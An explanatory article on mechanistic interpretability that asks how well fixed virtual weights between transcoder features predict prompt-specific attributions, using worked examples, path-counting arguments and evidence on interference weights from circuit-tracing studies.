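# How well dataset-wide feature connections predict prompt-specific attributions

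## Features, fixed connections and attributions

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that uses a neural network's weights and internal activity to try to explain how it computes its outputs. In language models, researchers often break the computation into features, units that respond to a recognizable pattern such as Polish surnames or semicolons in citations, and then study how one feature drives another. They calculate the virtual weight between two features by multiplying out the trained weights between them, so it is the same for every input. An attribution measures how much the earlier feature contributed to the later one on a particular prompt. How well virtual weights predict attributions affects whether researchers can work out how features interact from the weights alone or must trace each prompt separately.

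### The residual stream and superposition

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each part computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer reads from it with a linear map and writes to it by addition. After the last layer, another linear map turns the vector into logits, which are scores for each candidate next token.

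Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head computes an attention pattern, which sets how much each position takes from each earlier one, and then adds a linearly transformed mix of those earlier vectors to the stream. The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get the values of its neurons, applies a nonlinear function to them, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the stream's size. The nonlinear function makes it hard to trace an effect through the layer, because the size of the effect depends on everything else in the input.

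Elhage and colleagues pointed out that because the residual stream is a plain sum, any two layers have an implicit connection, however far apart they are. This connection is the product of the earlier layer's output weights and the later layer's input weights, which they called virtual weights. The virtual weight between two features applies the same idea to individual features instead of whole layers.

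Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which is a problem for using neurons as the unit of analysis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied one explanation, called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions. In one experiment, they trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When the features were rarely active, it stored extra ones in overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, where one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbors. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers thought it very unclear how much carries over to real networks.

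The residual stream of a large model is crowded. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, about 100 times as many neurons as dimensions have written to the stream.

### Transcoders

The sparse autoencoder, an earlier tool for extracting features from superposition, reproduces a model's activations at one point using a wide layer in which only a few units are active at a time. It can find features before and after an MLP but gives no fixed connection between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, use surnames to illustrate the problem. Suppose an experiment on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames before the MLP activates some feature after it. The experiment can't show whether a feature for English surnames would do the same on another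 prompt, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without the later one, because the effect passes through the MLP's nonlinearity and changes with the input. Averaging over many prompts measures the general effect but not the effect on a particular prompt.

Their remedy was to replace the MLP. A transcoder is a wide network with one hidden layer that learns to produce the MLP's output from the MLP's input while keeping few hidden units active:

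$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and $z$ lists the feature activations. Training minimizes the squared difference between the transcoder's output and the MLP's, plus a penalty on the total activation. A feature's encoder vector, a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$, is the direction it reads from the residual stream. Its decoder vector, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction it writes. A feature's preactivation is its value before the ReLU.

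Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* that a transcoder's nonlinearity is easier to work with because it acts on sparse units that people can often interpret. An analysis can treat those units as its nodes and only has to trace the linear steps between them. In a blind comparison of 50 random transcoder features and 50 sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-410M, a small open model, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable.

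Two qualifications apply to any analysis built on these features. First, some of the features are just neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found, in most of the transcoders it examined, a distinct cluster of features whose encoder and decoder both line up closely with the same MLP neuron. Second, a transcoder only imitates the original model, and the survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that it may reach the right outputs by shortcuts or memorization. A weight between two transcoder features therefore describes the original model only to the extent that the transcoder computes those outputs in the same way.

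### The virtual weight

Take a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer, at the same token position. When the source is active with strength $a_s$, it adds $a_s$ times its decoder vector $d_s$ to the residual stream. That term stays in the sum, alongside whatever other components write. The target's preactivation is the inner product of the whole stream with the target's encoder vector $e_t$, plus a constant. An inner product with a sum is a sum of inner products, so the source's own part is

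$$a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t)$$

The activation $a_s$ changes from prompt to prompt. The inner product does not, once training is over, and for a per-layer transcoder it is the virtual weight:

$$V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t$$

In a three-dimensional stream, a decoder vector of (2, 0, 1) and an encoder vector of (1, 5, −1) give a virtual weight of 2 + 0 − 1 = 1. If the source has activation 3 on a prompt, it adds 3 to the target's preactivation through this connection. If the source is inactive, it adds nothing. With a negative virtual weight, an active source lowers the target's preactivation.

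Dunefsky and colleagues published this factorization in 2024, calling $a_s$ the "input-dependent" factor and $d_s \cdot e_t$ the "input-invariant" one. Their derivation assumes that the target is active, so that the ReLU passes its preactivation through unchanged, and that the transcoder approximates the MLP closely enough to replace it. Ge and colleagues called the same property edge invariance. They predicted that if a source was a main contributor to a target on one input, the target should largely be active on other inputs where the source is active, unless features with negative connections interfere. They offered this as intuition and did not test it across a corpus.

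A case study by Dunefsky and colleagues on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, best shows what the two factors are useful for. They picked a feature in one of the later layers and tried to interpret it without reading any text that activated it. On one prompt, known to them only by its index number, they traced which earlier features contributed most. They then identified those features from fixed weights, by checking which tokens in the vocabulary had embeddings that matched each encoder vector. The contributors were features for semicolons, years, an opening parenthesis and surnames. From this they guessed that the target fires on semicolons inside parenthetical citations, and the strongest examples in the dataset confirmed it. The result is encouraging, but activations on the prompt selected the connections and fixed weights only helped to label them, so it shows little about how well the weights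 alone would have done.

*Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the formula to image models, using a transcoder that keeps only the *k* most active features. In this case, the derivation holds for the features kept on a given image.

In March 2025, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, extended the method by using cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). A CLT feature reads from the stream at one layer and writes to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, with a separate decoder vector for each. This shortens chains of near-duplicate features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features, which the CLT collapsed into features in the first layer. However, a CLT can skip steps that the original model takes.

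Since a CLT feature writes several times before a distant target reads, its virtual weight adds up those writes:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot e_t$$

where $\ell_s$ and $\ell_t$ are the layers of source and target, and $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector for layer $\ell$. For a source in layer 3 and a target in layer 6, the decoder vectors for layers 3, 4 and 5 count. The one for layer 6 does not, because the target reads the stream before its own layer's MLP output arrives. With a per-layer transcoder there is only one decoder vector and the sum shrinks to the simpler formula.

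### Attributions and attribution graphs

A source can also reach a target through attention heads, which carry its signal from one position to another, and the virtual weight leaves those routes out. An attribution includes them. Ameisen and colleagues define it as

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ is the rate at which the target's preactivation changes with the source's activation on that prompt, with certain parts of the model held fixed. One of these is the attention patterns. Another is the normalization denominators: before a layer reads the stream, the model divides the vector by a measure of its overall size, and that divisor depends on everything in the vector. Both keep the values they had on the prompt. The calculation also stops at the outputs of the MLPs, since transcoder features already account for what happens inside them. What remains between one feature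 and the next is multiplication by constants and addition, so the attributions flowing into a target add up to its preactivation. They do not add up to its activation in the same way, because the feature's own threshold is still nonlinear.

Because attention patterns are held fixed, an attribution shows what a head carried from one token to another, but not why the head attended there.

For per-layer transcoders, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, write the attribution in a form that makes the comparison with the virtual weight easy to see:

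$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(d_s \cdot J\, e_t)$$

The matrix $J$ describes how a change in the stream just after the source affects the stream just before the target, with the nonlinear parts held constant. If $J$ were the identity matrix, the attribution would equal the source's activation times the virtual weight. In a real model, $J$ also includes the paths through attention.

The literature uses "virtual weight" for both the fixed $V_{st}$, which can be computed from the weights alone, and $w_{s \to t}$, which depends on the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues use the term for $V_{st}$ when they discuss connections across all inputs, but for $w_{s \to t}$ elsewhere in the same paper. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also uses it for $w_{s \to t}$.

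The attributions on one prompt form an attribution graph. Its nodes are the active features at each token position, the token embeddings, the output logits, and error nodes. An error node represents the part of an MLP's output at one layer and position that the transcoder did not reconstruct. Error nodes feed into other nodes but have no inputs, and including them makes the graph's activations and logits exactly match the real model's.

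*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how the software tool circuit-tracer computes the edges. For each target feature, the tool inserts the feature's encoder vector as a gradient at the MLP's input and runs the model backward with the nonlinear parts fixed. The edge from each earlier feature is the gradient at that feature multiplied by its decoder vector and its activation, so one backward pass gives every edge into the target.

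In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feeding features that promote the right initial letters, which feed features that promote "DAG". Graphs start out much larger than this. About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even short prompts can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behavior explained by about a fifth. A person then has to group and label the remaining nodes.

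### Why a fixed description would be worth having

An attribution graph takes a lot of work and explains only one prompt. A prompt with a different acronym activates other features under other attention patterns, so the researcher has to draw a new graph. Fixed weights have to be computed only once and apply to every input. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes the goal as reading a neural network the way people read a computer program.

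These connections are hard to analyze because there are so many of them. The largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on their 18-layer research model has 10 million features, and so nearly fifty trillion pairs of features in different layers, each with a virtual weight. Many of those weights may be interference weights, by-products of superposition that do nothing useful for the model. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) write in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that their team studied attribution graphs mainly to avoid these weights, although they still consider analysis across all inputs necessary for the most ambitious version of the field.

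The question is how closely a target's largest virtual weights match its largest attributions on real prompts. If they match closely, a researcher can list a feature's inputs once, from the weights, and expect the list to hold on new prompts. Otherwise, the weights are closer to a list of possible connections, and the researcher still has to run the model to find out which ones it uses.

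## What the algebra guarantees and what it leaves open

We can answer part of this question without an experiment. The residual stream is a sum, so a target's preactivation on one prompt splits exactly into a few kinds of input, and virtual weights fully account for only one of them.

### The parts of a preactivation

Take a target feature $t$ at one token position and leave normalization aside for now. Its preactivation is

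$$h_t = \underbrace{\sum_s a_s V_{st}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{T_t}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{M_t}_{\text{embedding}} + \underbrace{E_t}_{\text{error}} + b_t$$

The sum runs over features in earlier layers at the target's own position. The attention term $T_t$ includes every contribution that passed through at least one attention head, whether it started at a feature, a token embedding or an error node. The embedding term $M_t$ is the direct contribution from the token embedding at the target's position. $E_t$ is the direct contribution from the error nodes at that position, and $b_t$ collects the constants. Multi-step paths have no separate term because their effect is already included in the activations of the features along them.

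An attribution graph groups the same input by where it starts. As Ameisen and colleagues note, an edge between two features adds the direct contribution to whatever the source sends through attention. For a source at the target's own position, that gives

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,(V_{st} + R_{st})$$

where $R_{st}$ is what the attention heads add per unit of activation on this prompt.

There are fixed numbers inside the attention term too. Dunefsky and colleagues show that a source's contribution through a single head is

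$$a_s\,\alpha\,(W_{OV}\,d_s \cdot e_t)$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention the head pays to the source's position and $W_{OV}$ is the head's fixed matrix for transforming what it copies. The factor in parentheses works like a virtual weight for that head. But each pair of features has one such number for every head between them and for every sequence of heads, and $\alpha$ changes with the prompt.

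The error term has no comparable fixed factor. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that reconstruction errors are specific to each input, so a transcoder model corrected with the errors from one input matches the original model only on that input.

In a transcoder that keeps only the *k* most active features, like the one in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, a target with a high preactivation is still set to zero if at least *k* other features have higher preactivations. A source can therefore deactivate a target by raising the preactivations of other features, even if the virtual weight between the source and the target is zero.

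### What holds by construction

For one source and one target at one token, the direct term is exactly proportional to the source's activation. That activation is never negative, so the term is either zero or has the same sign as the virtual weight. This relation follows from arithmetic, so checking it alone only tests whether the code is correct.

Virtual weights can misrank the direct terms of several sources because each source has its own activation. A source with a virtual weight of 0.2 and an activation of 10 contributes 2, while one with a weight of 0.9 and an activation of 1 contributes only 0.9. Virtual weights rank the direct terms correctly when the active sources have similar activations, or when the weights vary much more than the activations do. The algebra doesn't determine how often either condition holds in a real model.

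The virtual weight between two features, however large, contributes nothing when they are at different token positions, because only attention moves information between positions. In Dunefsky and colleagues' case study of semicolons in citations, the semicolon features were at the same token as the target. The features for the year, the surname and the opening parenthesis were one, two and six tokens earlier, so they could reach the target only through attention.

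Normalization divides the whole vector by the same number, so it rescales every input to the target equally. It doesn't change the order of the inputs or the fraction that arrives by each route. LayerNorm, a common form of normalization, also subtracts the vector's mean, but that step is fixed and linear, so a researcher can fold it into the encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues account for normalization by multiplying by a scaling constant, which they estimate from the vector's length before and after normalization.

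The shared factor does matter when a researcher pools connections into different targets. Ameisen and colleagues report that the length of the residual stream grows exponentially through the layers of their 18-layer model, as others had found in GPT-2 and Pythia. The same activation and virtual weight therefore produce a smaller attribution in a later layer, where the divisor is larger. A pooled ranking can look poor even if the weights order the inputs to each target perfectly. Ranking the inputs to each target separately and averaging the results avoids this.

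### A worked example

Suppose four sources, P, Q, R and S, feed one target at the same token. S has the largest virtual weight but is never active. To keep the sums short, the embedding term and the constants are zero.

| Input | Virtual weight | Activation on prompt A | Contribution on A | Activation on prompt B | Contribution on B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 6 | 5.4 |
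| Q | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.0 |
| R | 0.2 | 10 | 2.0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| S | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention | | | 3.0 | | 1.0 |
| Error | | | 0.6 | | 1.4 |
| Total | | | 8.0 | | 10.0 |

On prompt B, the virtual weights put the three active sources in the right order, and on prompt A they put them in exactly the wrong one. How good the agreement looks depends on the measure and on which sources it includes:

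| Measure | Prompt A | Prompt B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spearman correlation, active sources | −1 | +1 |
| Spearman correlation, all four sources | −1 | −0.2 |
| Top-2 overlap, active sources | 50% | 100% |
| Top-2 overlap, all four sources | 0% | 50% |
| Direct share | 55% | 76% |

### What each measure misses

Most of these measures have counterparts in older work on explaining individual predictions. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists about what it means for two explanations of the same prediction to disagree. Of the 25, 24 said that importance scores from different methods were not directly comparable. They looked instead at which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Virtual weights and attributions are not directly comparable either, because a virtual weight is a contribution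 per unit of activation and an attribution is the contribution itself.

Rank agreement is how similarly two measures order the same connections. The usual statistic is the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to +1 for an identical one. With $n$ connections and no ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i \delta_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $\delta_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of connection $i$. On prompt B with all four sources, S moves from first to last and each of the others moves up one place. The squared differences add up to 12, and $\rho = 1 - 72/60 = -0.2$. (Krishna and colleagues use "rank agreement" for a stricter measure, the fraction of the top *k* inputs that hold exactly the same position in both lists. On prompt A, that would be one in three, because Q is second in both.)

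The Spearman correlation ignores the size of the contributions, so swapping two negligible connections counts as much as swapping the two largest. It is also very sensitive to inactive sources, because they all tie at zero. Suppose 1% of sources are active and no attribution is negative. Even if the active sources are the ones with the largest weights, and their attributions rank in the same order as their weights, the ties limit the correlation over all sources to about 0.17. In Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, an average of 88 of the 10 million features are active on a token, which would lower the limit to roughly 0.005. A Spearman correlation therefore means little unless the reader knows which connections it includes.

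Using only active sources avoids the ties but also removes the mistakes that would matter most to someone reading the weights alone, such as S in the example. Pruning removes more of these mistakes. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* drops edges whose attribution is below a small threshold, which is sensible for drawing a readable graph. But comparing virtual weights with attributions on only the remaining edges would leave out every large weight with a negligible attribution.

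Top-*k* overlap is the fraction of the *k* largest connections on one list that are also among the *k* largest on the other. It comes closest to measuring whether a target's strongest fixed inputs are also its strongest inputs on a prompt. It does not reflect the order within the top *k* or anything ranked below it, and it needs a chance baseline. In the example, with *k* = 3 and only active sources included, the overlap is 100% on both prompts because there are only three active sources.

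Krishna and colleagues also compared two methods that differ in a similar way to a virtual weight and an attribution. One scores an input by the gradient, which is how fast the model's output changes with that input. The other multiplies the gradient by the input's value, and Dunefsky and colleagues note that their own attributions are of this second kind. On a dataset about criminal defendants, which had seven input variables, the two methods disagreed strongly on every measure and for every model. On news articles, they shared 61% of their top 11 words. Eleven words is about a quarter of an average text in that dataset, so the overlap expected by chance is roughly 25%. The comparison is only an analogy, and it probably overstates how well virtual weights agree with attributions, because the researchers recalculated the gradient for every input, whereas a virtual weight stays the same.

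Sign agreement is the fraction of the top *k* connections that appear on both lists with the same sign. Direct terms always have the sign of the virtual weight, so if an attribution between two features at the same token has the opposite sign, attention must have outweighed the direct path. The measure is therefore useful for detecting attention effects strong enough to flip the sign, but it misses weaker ones. It also misses much of the inhibition in a model. A source with a strongly negative weight may keep the target from activating, and attribution graphs normally include only active features, so there would be no attribution to compare.

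The direct share is the fraction of a target's total input that arrives along direct paths from features. It is 55% on prompt A (4.4 out of 8.0) and 76% on prompt B (7.6 out of 10.0). It measures the fraction of the input that virtual weights could account for, but not whether they rank the features' contributions correctly. If prompt A had no attention or error input, its direct share would be 100%, but its Spearman correlation would still be −1.

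Attention can even improve the ranking. Suppose 1.5 of the 3.0 units of attention input on prompt A came from P, through heads that attend to their own position. P's full attribution would then be 2.4, the largest of the three, and the correlation would rise from −1 to +0.5.

Inputs of opposite sign cause another problem for the direct share. If direct paths contribute +5 and attention contributes −4, the total is 1 and the direct share is 500%. Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values before normalizing the inputs to a node, which here would give 5 out of 9, or 56%. But that result depends on how finely the researcher divides the input. If the 3.0 units of attention input on prompt A were the sum of +8 from one source and −5 from another, counting them separately would reduce the direct share from 55% to 24%.

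Cancellation like this occurs in trained models. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a feature that fires on newlines, although its largest positive direct weights come from token positions. Attention also carries position information to it, and the two inputs nearly cancel, leaving a roughly constant sum. Taking absolute values would count both inputs at full size, even though together they barely help predict when the feature fires.

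Every measure that ranks sources by virtual weight also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If you divide a source's encoder vector, bias and threshold by ten and multiply its decoder vector by ten, its activations shrink tenfold and its outgoing virtual weights grow tenfold, but the transcoder's output doesn't change. Attributions don't change either, because they are the product of activation and virtual weight. Rescaling R this way in the example raises its virtual weight from 0.2 to 2.0, which moves the Spearman correlation among active sources from −1 to +0.5 on prompt A and from +1 to −0.5 on prompt B. Training doesn't necessarily fix the scale. The sparsity penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use multiplies each activation by the length of the feature's decoder vectors, so rescaling doesn't affect it. Rescaling every source so that its decoder vectors have a combined length of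 one would at least make different transcoders comparable.

### Attention layers and the number of paths

The algebra also suggests how agreement should change with layer distance. At each attention layer between two features, a signal can stay in the residual stream or go through one of the layer's $H$ heads. With $k$ attention layers in between, there are

$$(1+H)^k$$

linear paths between features at the same token, and only one of them stays in the residual stream throughout. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, break this kind of count down by length: $\binom{k}{m}H^m$ paths go through exactly $m$ heads. In a language model, heads attend only to the current token and earlier ones, so a signal that has moved to a later token can't come back. All the paths between two features at the same token therefore stay at that token.

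With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 paths across one attention layer, 2,197 across three and about 4.8 million across six.

The number of attention layers between two features depends on the architecture. In most transformers, each layer runs attention first and then the MLP, so a signal between features in adjacent layers crosses one attention layer. The Pythia models run the two in parallel, as Dunefsky and colleagues mention in a footnote, so the signal crosses none. For two features at the same token in adjacent Pythia layers, the attribution should therefore equal the activation times the virtual weight exactly, apart from normalization. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature in layer 3 feeds a target in layer 6 through three writes, which cross three, two and one attention layers, so the layer distance of three overstates how much attention lies between them.

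The number of paths is a poor guide to how much they contribute. Each step through a head multiplies the signal by an attention weight, which is at most 1, and by the head's own matrix. Suppose there are three attention layers with 12 heads each, each token's attention weight on itself is 0.1 in every head, and the head matrices otherwise leave the size of a signal's effect on the target unchanged. If all the attention paths affect the target in the same direction, their total contribution is about 9.6 times that of the direct path. If the same paths have random signs, their total contribution is typically about 0.64 times that of the direct path.

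Dong and colleagues found that most paths mattered very little in small transformers trained on three tasks: memorizing random labels, sorting letters and finding the outer points of a set. They tested random samples of paths of each length separately. The memorization model had six layers with two heads each, which gives 729 paths, and only 12 of these go through exactly one head. Those short paths alone reached an accuracy above 80%, while the longer ones did little better than guessing. Paths that skipped every head were useless, probably because they carry nothing from other tokens. The experiment measured a model's final output on toy tasks, so it doesn't show how much attention contributes between two features in a language model.

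Virtual weights should predict attributions less well as more attention layers separate the two features. This expectation needs testing, and it could be wrong if heads attend little to their own token or if the attention paths mostly cancel.

### Chance overlaps in a large dictionary

Dictionary size should matter for a different reason: the more features share the residual stream, the more of their vectors line up by accident. A simple model shows how often. Suppose the vectors are independent random directions of length one in $d$ dimensions. Their inner products then average zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$, and are close to normally distributed. Among $N$ sources, the number whose virtual weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$ is roughly proportional to

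$$N e^{-\tau^2 d/2}$$

Setting this expression to one gives an estimate of the largest chance weight:

$$V_{\max} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}$$

The largest weight therefore grows very slowly with dictionary size, while the number of weights above a fixed threshold grows in proportion to it. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, and the transcoders that Dunefsky and colleagues trained on it have 32 times as many features, or 24,576 per layer. The formula, which gives slight overestimates, puts the largest chance weight from one layer into a target at about 0.16. Ten times as many features would raise it only to 0.18, but would increase the number of chance weights above 0.1 from about 70 to about 700.

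This is an idealization, because trained vectors are neither random nor independent, and they often differ in length. Related features point in similar directions, which makes large weights cluster. A bigger dictionary also changes the features. Ameisen and colleagues found that features that promote a particular word became more specialized as their transcoders grew, so genuine connections change along with accidental ones.

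The one-layer model in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* provides a rough check. Its virtual weights from the token "IN" to the 4,096 possible output tokens are approximately normally distributed, as the idealization predicts. However, their median size is about a third of the largest, whereas in a normal distribution centered on zero it would be closer to a sixth. A normal shape also doesn't prove that the weights are accidental, since useful weights could be distributed the same way.

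Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a related idea in their method for describing features from weights. They assume that a fixed connection is meaningful only if it is a statistical outlier, much larger than the others. The random-vector model gives some reason to prefer this rule to a fixed cutoff. In the GPT-2 example, the cutoff would need to rise by only about a tenth to keep the expected number of accidental connections constant in a dictionary ten times larger. The rule would still miss a genuine connection whose weight is small.

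A larger dictionary should lower some measures of agreement much more than others. The list of a target's largest virtual weights across the whole dictionary will fill up with accidental entries, so its top-*k* overlap with the attributions on a prompt should fall. A ranking of only the active sources has far fewer candidates. With 100 active sources in 768 dimensions, the largest chance weight is about 0.11, however many inactive features the dictionary contains. The number of active features doesn't have to grow with the dictionary, and it stayed roughly constant as Ameisen and colleagues enlarged the transcoders for their 18-layer model. Agreement among active sources could therefore stay the same while agreement with the dictionary-wide list falls.

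## Evidence from co-activation across a large corpus

The random-vector model predicts that many of a target's largest virtual weights are accidental. One way to check this is to run a trained model over a large corpus and record which features are ever active together. Attribution graphs normally include only active features, so two features that are never active together have no direct attribution between them, however large their virtual weight. Co-activation is only a proxy for attribution, because it shows whether a connection could contribute but not how much it did.

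### Why unrelated features have large weights between them

Interference weights are by-products of superposition and can be harmful to the model as well as useless. They arise because training doesn't set virtual weights directly. It shapes each decoder vector to help reconstruct MLP outputs and each encoder vector to detect when its feature should fire. Every decoder vector has some inner product with every later encoder vector, even if the two features are unrelated. If the features never occur in the same context, a large weight between them has almost no effect on the model's performance, so training does little to shrink it.

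Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature that clearly promotes the output token "15", though the tokens it promotes most also include "gag", "duty" and "temper". They think the connections to those three tokens hardly matter. "Duty", for example, is very unlikely to be a plausible next word when the feature is active, so raising its score a little doesn't make the model choose it.

Olah and colleagues reproduced the effect in a toy model. It compresses 100 features into 20 numbers and then tries to recover them:

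$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

The effective weights between input and output features are the entries of $U = W^{\top}W$. Each entry, like a virtual weight, is an inner product of two feature directions. With only 20 dimensions, the model cannot reach the ideal in which each of the 100 features connects only to itself and $U$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If all 100 directions have length one, the squared entries of $U$ must add up to at least 100²/20 = 500, and the diagonal contributes only 100. The other 9,900 entries must have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.2. The model can still work because each feature is active only 2% of the time, so few of them interfere at once.

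To separate useful weights from interference, Olah and colleagues measured how much the model's loss (its error on the training task) changed when they removed each weight. They also trained a second copy of the model from a different random start. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, while the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other.

In this simple model, the useful weights are mostly the large ones. Olah and colleagues therefore built a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a more complicated set of connections to learn. Useful and interference weights overlapped in size in this version, so no cutoff could separate them.

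Another variation had two sets of 100 features. Only one set could be active at a time, so features from different sets never fired together. The weights between the two sets varied more than the weights within each set, and some were very large and negative. A likely reason is that a negative weight does no harm when the target should be off, because the ReLU turns any negative value into zero. Olah and colleagues describe all these results as very preliminary, and the models are far simpler than a language model.

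### Counting co-activations in an 18-layer model

Ameisen and colleagues looked for the same pattern in their 18-layer research model. They sampled 1,000 features, evenly across layers, from those that were active on addition prompts and appeared in pruned attribution graphs. They then calculated the virtual weights for all the input and output connections of these features. They called a connection unused if its two features were never active together in about 150 million tokens of the transcoder's training data.

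Most of the weights were small, and most of the small ones were unused. In many of the size ranges they plotted, fewer than 10% of the connections joined features that ever fired together. This is roughly what you'd expect from unrelated features. In the largest transcoder for this model, an average feature is active on about nine tokens per million. Two such features firing independently would coincide about 0.01 times in 150 million tokens, so only about 1% of pairs would ever do so. (The sampled features may be more common than average, which would raise that figure.)

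Large negative weights were much rarer among feature pairs that activated together than among all pairs. Ameisen and colleagues did not find this surprising, because a large negative weight can prevent the target from activating when the source does.

The result for large positive weights is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to interpret a model from its weights. Even beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion of connections were unused. If the transcoder was the one with 10 million features, the 1,000 sampled features have about nine billion connections, and roughly 9,000 of them, or about nine per feature, lie beyond that percentile. A researcher who sorted a feature's connections by weight would see these first.

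An unused positive weight still raises the target's preactivation whenever the source is active, but other inputs or the target's threshold keep the target off.

Ameisen and colleagues call the evidence suggestive rather than conclusive, because the sample may have missed the tokens on which some connections act. The sample was about a twentieth of the 3 billion tokens used to train the largest transcoder. A pair of features that fires together once in 500 million tokens would do so about six times in the full training data, but a random sample of 150 million tokens would have a 74% chance of missing it. Some of the connections that appear unused could therefore be useful but rarely active. The proportions may also differ for other features, since the ones studied came from addition prompts.

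*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a later study by the same team, measured interference by its effect on the loss. It acknowledges that the earlier work had called unused weights interference "without further evidence".

### Averaging the direct attribution

Counting co-activations treats a pair that fires together once the same as a pair that does so constantly. An average of the direct attribution takes both frequency and strength into account. On one token, the direct attribution from source $s$ to target $t$ is $a_s V_{st}$, and it counts only if the target is active. Averaging over all tokens gives the expected residual attribution, or ERA:

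$$\mathrm{ERA}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s V_{st}\big] = V_{st}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)\,a_s\big]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_t>0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. The virtual weight is the same on every token, so it factors out of the average. The rest is a statistic of the two features' activations, which a researcher can collect in one pass over a corpus. Ameisen and colleagues credit Dunefsky and colleagues with computing this quantity earlier. It is close to an average of all attribution graphs at a single token position, but it omits everything that arrives through attention.

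ERA gives full weight to tokens where the target is barely active, and weak activations often have little to do with a feature's main meaning. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also define a target-weighted version, TWERA, which gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{st} = V_{st}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\,a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

When you rank the outputs of one source, ERA favors targets that fire often. TWERA corrects for this by dividing by each target's overall activity.

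Rescaling a source doesn't change its ERA or TWERA, so both averages also avoid the problem of arbitrary scale.

The four sources in the earlier worked example show what the averages can and can't fix. Suppose the corpus contains only prompts A and B, and the target's activation equals its total input, which is 8 on A and 10 on B.

| Source | Virtual weight | Mean activation | ERA | TWERA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
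| P | 0.9 | 3.5 | 3.15 | 3.40 |
| Q | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.75 | 1.78 |
| R | 0.2 | 5.5 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| S | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both averages move S, which is never active, from first place to last. They rank the other three in the order P, Q, R, which is correct for prompt B but the reverse of the correct order for prompt A. An average over the corpus can therefore remove unused connections and still rank the others incorrectly for a particular prompt.

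### The "say a game name" feature

Ameisen and colleagues compared the largest virtual weights and the largest TWERA values of a layer 13 feature that promotes the names of games. This comparison tests how well the weights predict average direct attributions.

The feature's connections made little sense when ranked by virtual weight. Two of the 20 largest output connections led to other features labeled "say a game name", but most of the others led to features for unrelated subjects, including base64 text, calendar dates, peptides, electric cars and oil refinement. The input connections made even less sense, as the researchers labeled nine of the top 20 "unclear" and none of the other labels mentioned games.

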